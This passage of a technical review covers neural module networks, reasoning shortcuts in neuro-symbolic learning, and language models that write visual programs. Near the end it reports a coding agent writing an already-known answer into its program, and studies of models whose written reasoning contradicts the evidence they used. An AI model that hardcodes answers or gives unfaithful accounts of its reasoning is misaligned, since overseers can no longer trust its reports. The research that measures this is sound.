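Subramanian and colleagues found that more faithful networks were no better at handling new combinations of modules on NLVR2, and the least faithful one tended to do best. One would expect faithfulness to help, since each module would then do only its own job. In the first test, they trained the networks on programs of up to seven modules and tested them on longer ones. In the second, they trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on programs with two or more. In the third, they trained on programs that never combined `filter` with `with-relation` and tested on programs that did.

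The text network gave the opposite result. The team trained it on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than", with correct programs throughout. Labels for module outputs raised its score on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3.

The experiments do not explain the difference. Even the best visual modules, with an F1 of 0.47, may have been too unreliable to combine well. A flexible counter can compensate for such errors in both familiar and unfamiliar programs. The text network's labels, by contrast, directly trained it to pick out the numbers that both kinds of question need.

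Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, argue that recognizing symbols correctly is necessary but not sufficient for handling new combinations. On visual logic puzzles such as Sudoku, a model trained to output the solution in a single step failed on unfamiliar digits, new rules and longer chains of deduction, while a model trained to improve its solution over many steps did well. They call the first model "grounding-only", but it learned from completed puzzles rather than labeled digits. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of training on many steps than for what correct recognition achieves alone.

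### A more favorable result in simple scenes

A year before the NLVR2 test, Liu and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion with CLEVR-Ref+, in which a network marks the objects that a phrase describes. They used the network's last module, Segment, to draw a mask at every step. The correct masks can be computed from CLEVR's known scenes and programs, without human annotators.

Liu and colleagues scored each mask by dividing the area it shared with the correct mask by the total area the two covered. With correct programs, the final masks averaged 0.82, and the masks at most intermediate steps were also good. They believed nobody had shown so directly before, with measurements, that neural modules do the jobs they were designed for.

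The exception was `unique`, which should pass on a single selected object unchanged. The overlap fell by an average of 0.66 after this step, because the mask often covered roughly everything except the object. The mask was good again one step later. In the example about the cube to the right of the large metal sphere, the mask after `unique` might cover everything but that sphere, while the mask after `relate[right]` would correctly cover the objects to its right. In this dataset, only `relate` and the modules that look for a shared property can follow `unique`, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the network uses `unique` to prepare the feature map for them.

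The team also wrote 10,000 phrases that describe nothing in the image, such as "the red sphere" when there is no sphere. The training data included no such phrases. The network correctly marked nothing for just over a quarter of them, and marked eight pixels or fewer for just over a third. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the modules do their jobs, but the network still marked something for most of these phrases.

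Several differences could explain why these modules did so much better than those on NLVR2. CLEVR has only a few kinds of objects, and they are easy to tell apart. The network was also rewarded for marking the right objects, which is close to what each intermediate step should do, whereas a true-or-false label gives little information about location. Finally, the network had no counting module that could do the earlier modules' work. Its good masks are therefore weak evidence about module networks that answer questions about photographs.

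### Right answers from wrong concepts

A neuro-symbolic system runs written code, which avoids the problem of modules that don't do what their names say. But it can still take a reasoning shortcut, answering correctly with concepts attached to the wrong things. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes these shortcuts as unintended optima, because training does not favor the intended solution over them.

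*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example in which a network reads handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and correct code adds them in pairs. The network learns only from the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If it reads each digit separately and consistently, three ways of reading the digits fit all four sums.

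| Handwritten digits | Intended reading | Merged | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 together | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 and 4 together | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

In the "merged" column, the network reads both 2 and 4 as 3. In the last column, it swaps 2 and 4. Both readings give the right answer on all the training examples, but not on a new pair, 3 and 4. The right answer is 7, but the merged reading gives 5 and the swapped one gives 3.

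Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training sums rules out both wrong readings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests on the same task whether adding such sums helps a model learn the digits better.

The same thing can happen with objects. If every training question asked whether two objects have the same color, a system could swap "red" and "blue" throughout and never make a mistake. CLEVR also includes questions like "What color is the cube?", whose answers name the color. This is probably one reason the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which learned its concepts from answers, classified colors almost perfectly.

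Shortcuts matter more when people rely on the explanation or reuse the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly, but its explanation wrongly gives a red light as the reason. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

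### What answers alone can determine

The cause is visible in how such systems calculate the probability of an answer. Let *c* be a complete set of concepts for an image *x*, such as two digits, and let β be the written rule that turns concepts into an answer. The probability of the answer *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over every *c* for which β(*c*) = *y*. Training on answers tries to make this sum large. Moving probability from one *c* in the sum to another leaves the total unchanged, so training is indifferent to which of them is true.

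The main formal result is that a network with the wrong concepts can fit the training answers as well as one with the right concepts. This holds when two different sets of concepts produce the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping from inputs to concepts. Even unlimited, error-free data of the same kind does not help.

To count the shortcuts, let *g* be the true concepts and let α be a rule that replaces them with other concepts. A replacement goes unnoticed if

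β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every *g* in the training data. The number of shortcuts of this fixed kind is the number of rules α that pass this test, minus one for the rule that changes nothing.

Suppose a system uses a network to read two bits, then answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The network can read 00 or 11 as either of those pairs without changing the answer, and the same is true of 01 and 10. Two choices for each of the four pairs give 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, 15 of which are shortcuts that misread at least one pair. Requiring the same network to read each bit separately removes all but one of these shortcuts. The remaining one reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

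If the count is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts, provided that it cannot become more confident in an answer by spreading probability over concepts that lead to different answers. Standard probabilistic systems meet this condition. Adding two digits, for example, has no shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately and the training data contain all pairs, because two identical digits *d* have the sum 2*d*, which identifies *d*.

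Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every task. Their program can check individual tasks by searching for alternative readings, and can suggest extra constraints to remove them. The check needs explicit rules, so it does not apply to an end-to-end model. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that shortcuts can affect any system whose training objective does not measure the quality of its concepts, so changing the type of neuro-symbolic system does not solve the problem.

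### One labeled image per concept

A few labels can make a large difference. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, labeled examples that show the network what each concept looks like. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that needs no task-specific training objective.

The system receives one labeled image of each digit and makes altered copies of it. The more a new image resembles the labeled 7 and its copies, the higher the probability the system assigns to its being a 7. If two digits are known to sum to 10, nine pairs fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. Training favors the pairs that best match the labeled images.

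They compared this with an earlier method that also searches for combinations that fit the answer, but uses no labeled images. The share of digits read correctly rose from 27% to 96% on a task with sums of two digits, and from 32% to 99% on a task of checking whether a small Sudoku grid is valid. The earlier method's low score on Sudoku is unsurprising, because a valid grid remains valid if all the 1s and 2s trade places, so the answers contain no information about which digit is which.

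The labels account for most of this gain, since the older prototype method also had one labeled image per digit and classified the digits about as well. Handwritten digits are also an easy case because one picture of a 7 resembles most other 7s, while safety pins in photographs may look quite different from a single example.

Another option is to start with a model that already recognizes the concepts. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) had a pretrained vision-language model name the objects in an image, then applied the task's rule with exact code. On images with more objects, this worked better than training the whole model to give the answer directly. They note that this simple design is sufficient when the concepts are supervised, so it avoids the problem of learning them from answers.

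### Correct steps and steps that affect the answer

Subramanian and colleagues call a module faithful if its output is what a person would expect from its name. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term for an explanation that reflects the computation behind the answer. A step can meet either definition without meeting the other.

A step can be correct without affecting the answer. For example, even if the Meta Module Network displayed the right object at every step, its answer might have come from something else, because later steps never receive the displayed choice.

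A step can also determine the answer without being correct. In the digit example, the code adds the wrong digits, so a trace that lists them describes the computation accurately. Similarly, in the NLVR2 experiment, the summing counter receives only probabilities and every later step is a fixed formula, so the photographs can affect the answer only through these probabilities. Yet this version had an F1 of only 0.28. It often reached the right answer from the wrong boxes, which is possible because selecting one wrong object gives the same count as selecting one right object.

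The matching method also ignores every box with a probability of 0.5 or less, whereas the counter sums the probabilities of all boxes. If twenty boxes have a probability of 0.05 each, the score is computed as if the module had selected nothing, but the count is one.

To find out whether a step affects the answer, one has to change its output and rerun the rest of the network. For "All the dogs are black", one could replace the output of both `find[dogs]` steps with the correct boxes for the two dogs. The first count should then be 2. Removing the dog that is not black from both outputs should lower that count to 1 and change the answer to "true". If the answer stayed "false", the later steps would depend on something else. One could also keep the probabilities fixed and change the image features that the flexible counter receives. If the count changed, the selected boxes would not fully explain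 it.

Subramanian and colleagues did not run such tests. The summing counter's formulas already show how a change in the probabilities would affect the count, but only an experiment can show this for the flexible counter.

These experiments can also give misleading results. Modules often behave differently when their input is unlike anything in their training, as the CLOSURE questions showed. A module that normally uses the boxes might fail to respond to hand-made probabilities that are all exactly 0 or 1. The risk would be lower if the replacement were an output that the same network produced for another sentence about the same photographs.

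## 2022–2026: language models that write visual programs

Large language models removed most of the work of adapting a module network to a new dataset, because they had already learned from text and code how to break a request into steps. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, and *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) followed a few months later. In both systems, a language model writes a program that calls ready-made vision networks, and nothing needs further training.

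### Programs from a prompt

VisProg gives the language model GPT-3 a prompt containing some questions with their programs, followed by a new question, and GPT-3 writes a program for the new question. For GQA, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote example programs by hand for just 31 questions. VisProg has 20 modules. Some are pretrained networks, such as an object detector and the question-answering network ViLT, and others are ordinary code for cropping, counting or comparing. An interpreter runs the program line by line and displays the input and output of each step.

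ViperGPT uses Codex, a language model trained on code, to write ordinary Python. The prompt describes the available functions and gives examples of their use, but leaves out the code behind them. `find` runs an object detector called GLIP, and `simple_query` sends a question about part of the image to BLIP-2, a general vision-language model. For the running example, "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?", a program in this style would be

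```
def execute_command(image):
    image_patch = ImagePatch(image)
    sphere = image_patch.find("large metal sphere")[0]
    for cube in image_patch.find("cube"):
        if cube.horizontal_center > sphere.horizontal_center:
            return cube.simple_query("What color is this?")
```

The first `find` should return a box around the gray sphere. The loop then skips the yellow cube, which is further left, and sends the part of the image with the blue cube to BLIP-2.

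This approach removes several old obstacles. The modules work from the start, so the system does not have to learn programs and modules at the same time. The detector accepts any short phrase, and the system no longer depends on a fixed vocabulary. Because Python has loops, a few lines of it can express "What color is the object with a unique shape?", which Johnson and colleagues' program language could not.

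Perception remains an obstacle. If GLIP misses the sphere, `find` returns an empty list and the program stops with an error. The language model also writes the program without access to the image, so it cannot adapt the steps to what the image contains. Some steps are also less visible than in CLEVR's program, which filters by shape, material and size separately, because here a single call does all three. If GLIP ignored "large" and listed the green sphere first, the program would still answer "blue".

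On GQA, the programs scored about three points higher than the networks they called did alone. ViperGPT scored 48.1%, and BLIP-2 alone scored 44.7%. On a smaller sample of GQA questions, VisProg scored 50.5% with a majority vote over five prompts, and ViLT alone scored 47.8%. VisProg scored 48.2% with a single random prompt, so most of its gain came from the voting. Both systems scored far below the 63% the Neural State Machine reached in 2019, though that system was trained on GQA.

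Gupta and Kembhavi used VisProg's visible steps to find where it had gone wrong on tasks such as labeling the people in a picture, then reworded the instructions, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". The F1 score for labeling rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. However, they did not compare this with rewording by people who had seen only the wrong result, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

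### Training through the program

In a preliminary test, Wu, Lin and colleagues (*VDebugger*, 2024) attributed 58% of the errors of visual programs to faulty program logic. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, 2025) checked 100 examples from each of three datasets, with programs written by a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3. They found very few wrong programs, and most errors came from the vision networks instead.

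Improving those networks is difficult because nobody has labeled the right answer to each intermediate question. Normal execution also keeps only the top result of each step, which blocks backpropagation. Wan and colleagues' method, EVPG, keeps all the probabilities, much as the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner did with its masks. Suppose a program locates an object and then asks a question about it. If the detector gives box *k* the probability *b*ₖ, and the question-answering network gives answer *j* the probability *a*ⱼₖ when it looks at that box, the probability of answer *j* is

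*P*(*j*) = Σ *b*ₖ*a*ⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over the boxes. Fixed formulas then combine the intermediate answers. For two conditions with probabilities *p* and *q*, "and" gives *pq*, and "or" gives 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

One of their examples is "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" The network put the probability of a plastic laptop at 0.30, and the system wrongly answered "no". If the probability of a plastic chair was 0.20 (an invented figure), the formula gives "yes" a probability of 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.44. Training on the correct answer, "yes", raises this value. Its slope is 0.80 with respect to the laptop's probability and 0.70 with respect to the chair's, so training raises both, even if only one of the objects is plastic. After training, the laptop's probability was 0.99, which was right, but the final answer alone cannot determine which object is plastic,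 and this ambiguity permits reasoning shortcuts.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, BLIP inside programs | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| NLVR2, BLIP inside programs | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| GQA, InternVL1.5 inside programs | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| GQA, InternVL1.5 asked directly | 63.2 | 64.6 |

The last two rows reverse the 2023 result. InternVL1.5, a small vision-language model, scored about seven points higher when it received the whole question than when a program divided it up, and training did not close the gap. But the programs had a small advantage on unfamiliar data. After training on GQA, the program version scored 44.7% on questions about Open Images, another collection of photographs, and the direct version scored 42.7%.

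Wan and colleagues damaged some of the training programs by swapping modules or changing their inputs. With half the programs damaged, BLIP still reached 53.6% on GQA, well above its starting point. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on learning the steps in the programs.

### Rewarding each step

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, trained a vision-language model to write the programs. Their system handles questions about sets of objects, such as which soda on a shelf has the least sugar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, receives the image and the question and writes

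```
SELECT(MIN(sugar), FILTER(objects, class='soda'))
```

Fixed code then runs the program, using an object detector, a text reader and a table of product facts. To train and test the system, the team built Set-VQA, a collection of 110,000 images with questions and correct programs.

The training reward compares the objects selected at each step of the generated program with those selected by the correct program. Each step's score is the number of objects the two selections share, divided by the number of distinct objects across both. The total reward is the highest sum of scores that can be obtained by pairing the two programs' steps one to one. For example, if the correct filter selects three sodas and the generated one selects the same three plus a carton of juice, that step scores 3/4. If both programs then pick the same soda, the next step scores 1. A reward based only on the final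 answer would give the generated program full marks despite the error in its filter.

| Training method | Programs matching the correct one (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct programs | 77.2 | 73.5 |
| Then rewarding right answers | 79.5 | 86.1 |
| Then rewarding each step instead | 95.1 | 93.8 |

The middle row measures how often wrong programs gave right answers. Since 86.1% of answers were right but only 79.5% of programs matched the correct one, the system answered at least 6.6% of the questions correctly with a different program. Some of those programs may have been equivalent, because a match required identical text. Rewarding each step nearly solved the problem, but it requires a correct program for every training question, annotation that VisProg had made unnecessary.

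The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 38.6% on Set-VQA when asked directly, and 42.1% with the product facts in its prompt. The small model's lead of over 50 points exaggerates the value of programs, because the small model had trained on 80,000 examples from this benchmark while the large one had only a prompt. Answers also had to match the reference exactly, which penalizes a model that words them differently. The large model scored only 35.1% on questions drawn from GQA, which is surprisingly low given that the much smaller InternVL1.5 scored 63.2% on GQA itself.

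Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that wrong programs limit accuracy more than perception does, although they write that perception is now the bottleneck. Perfect object detection would raise accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 95.1%, and wrong programs account for the remaining 4.9%. But most of the errors Wan and colleagues report came from perception, so which source of error is larger depends on how complex the questions are and how hard the images are to read.

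### More objects, same rule

A fairer comparison trains the same model to answer directly. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* They trained it on images with three objects and tested it on images with more, keeping each task's rule the same and stating it in the prompt. The first task is to answer 1 if an odd number of the handwritten digits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The second is to decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same color. The third is to add two handwritten numbers. Their own system, VLC, uses the model without this training, and only to name the objects. It then applies the rule with an exact logical circuit.

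| Accuracy (%) | Odd or even, 3 digits | 7 digits | Same color, 3 objects | 7 objects | Addition, 3 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 71.7 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 | 27.0 | 1.9 |
| Direct answers, after training | 99.8 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 79.7 | 1.4 |
| ViperGPT | 85.7 | 42.7 | 96.6 | 84.7 | 19.7 | 0.0 |
| VLC | 97.4 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 54.6 | 52.1 |

With three objects, the trained model was almost perfect on the first two tasks, but with seven it did no better than the untrained model, so it had not learned the rules. A larger model did not help with the odd-or-even task, where direct answers on five digits stayed near 50% at sizes up to 32 billion weights. ViperGPT's programs were correct, but its detector often failed to find the digits. VLC held up best, and training its model to recognize digits in images containing three of them raised its odd-or-even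 score on seven digits from 60.3% to 83.8%.

This is good evidence for using exact code when the rule is known and the objects are easy to name. It is weaker evidence for using it on ordinary questions, where a system must work out the rule from the wording.

VLC also produced many right answers from wrong steps. With seven objects in the color task, the model named all the objects correctly in 62.4% of images, but the final answer was right in 92.2%. At least 29% of the answers were right despite an error in the list of objects. In the odd-or-even task, two misread digits can cancel out and still give the right answer.

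### How end-to-end models do now

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results on compositional questions in *Composition, Not Conversation*. They wrote 300 questions about 93 photographs, covering attributes, counting, spatial relations, hidden objects and chains of references. When given the whole image and question, Gemini-3.7-Flash answered 86.2% correctly, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B 72.9% and GPT-5.6-Luna 69.3%.

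Stronger models are available. On *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a test with images full of text and other information, GPT-6-Astra scored 82.5% on English questions and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.3%. The test does not isolate compositional reasoning, but these scores suggest that the best current models would also do better on Teja and colleagues' questions.

Smaller models still rely heavily on guessing from the question's wording. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.6% on CompHall, a compositional test where chance is 33.3%, and 46.8% when a plain gray image replaced the original. On 500 questions about parts and wholes, InternVL3-8B scored 94.8% with the image and 92.8% without it.

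Teja and colleagues also found a likely reason why dividing a question can lower accuracy. They cut each photograph into layers, one per object, and gave the models only the layers that a person would need to answer. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.3% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, and from 60.4% to 45.5% on average for eleven open models. Visual programs do something similar when they crop an object and query a model about it alone. A rectangular crop keeps some background, so cropping may reduce accuracy less.

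For an ordinary question about a photograph, then, asking a good multimodal model directly is usually the better choice. Programs still help when the answer depends on an exact rule with many conditions, or when a system has to handle more objects than it trained on. For example, *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns rules such as a food safety code into trees of "and", "or" and "not", and checks each condition against the objects, text and relations found in the image. On the team's own benchmark, the system's F1 score averaged 78.7 over four kinds of rules, compared with 51.9 for giving the rules and the image to the same model, Gemma 4 26B.

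However, generated programs do not always improve results. In the same tests, ViperGPT beat direct prompting on food safety and online content but lost to it on construction safety and advertising. The approach also remains niche. *From Structure to Synergy* (2026), a survey of perception in multimodal models, finds only "a small number of works" that use generated programs.

### What a program can hide

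Surís and colleagues claim that running the code with Python "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the connections between the steps. The comparison of horizontal positions in the running example really does decide which cube the program uses. But Codex could also have written

```
def execute_command(image):
    return ImagePatch(image).simple_query(
        "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?")
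```

This program is just as faithful in their sense, and it explains nothing, because BLIP-2 does all the reasoning inside one call.

Real programs come close to this. For the GQA question "Which kind of material is used to make the large door?", one of Wan and colleagues' programs locates the door, crops the image and then sends almost the same question to the question-answering network. Of their 76,267 training programs for NLVR2, 9,681 (13%) called a vision network no more than once. Some of the sentences these programs were written for may need only one visual check, so 13% is an upper limit on how often a program's only call hid several steps.

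The answer may also come from outside the program. According to *PropTest* (2024), visual programming systems use an end-to-end model as a fallback when the generated code fails. In those cases, the code does not show how the system reached its answer.

*Fact* (2024) uses program traces to teach multimodal models. It assumes that a program's reasoning is faithful if its answer is right. Results from Set-VQA and VLC show that the steps behind a right answer are often wrong. Wrong steps can still be faithful, but a model that learns from them will also learn the errors.

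A coding agent can also solve the problem before it writes any code. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the first frame of a video and had them write a program to draw the rest. The agents beat the best video-generation model overall. On one sequence puzzle, Claude Code worked out a method that would transfer to other images, while Codex, now the name of a coding agent, wrote the answer it had already identified into the program. Running that code reproduces the answer without showing how the agent found it. One safeguard is to reuse the same program on many images. *VisualCoding* (2026) refines a program on labeled examples of one type of task and then freezes it, so the program cannot simply contain the answer to a new image.

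*CodeV* (2025) measured a related failure in agents that crop or zoom into images while they reason. It checked whether the cropped regions contained the object in question. Agents with high accuracy often reached the right answer after cropping irrelevant regions or ignoring what the crop showed. Rewarding agents for useful crops as well as right answers made such failures much less common. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) proposed a stricter check, in which a second model answers the question from the cropped regions alone. Passing this check shows that the regions contain enough information to answer the question, but not that the first model used it.

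Surís and colleagues tested the effect of whole functions by disabling them, for example by making `find` always return the full image. On a task of locating described objects, disabling the vision functions or the Python operations lowered performance by similar amounts. This shows that both matter on average, but not that a particular answer depended on a particular step. To test that, a person can edit one variable in the program. In the first program above, replacing `sphere` with a box at the right edge of the image should leave the loop with no cube to return.

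A multimodal model's written reasoning offers no such guarantee, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted misleading cues in prompts and images. Even models trained specifically for reasoning rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, and many models reasoned correctly before abruptly switching to a different answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compared models' attention with the text they generated. In some cases, a model attended to the right evidence but then wrote a plausible explanation that contradicted it.

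Asking models to cite their evidence does not solve this. When Teja and colleagues asked for the image layers that supported each answer, Gemini-3.7-Flash gave the right answer and exactly the right layers for 47.4% of questions, and GPT-5.6-Luna did so for 34.8%. The test is strict, since one extra layer counts as an error, but they caution that even correct citations may not reflect a model's internal reasoning. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that models should instead have readable intermediate values on which the rest of the computation depends. Visual programs meet that requirement in their variables but not inside the networks that compute those variables' values.
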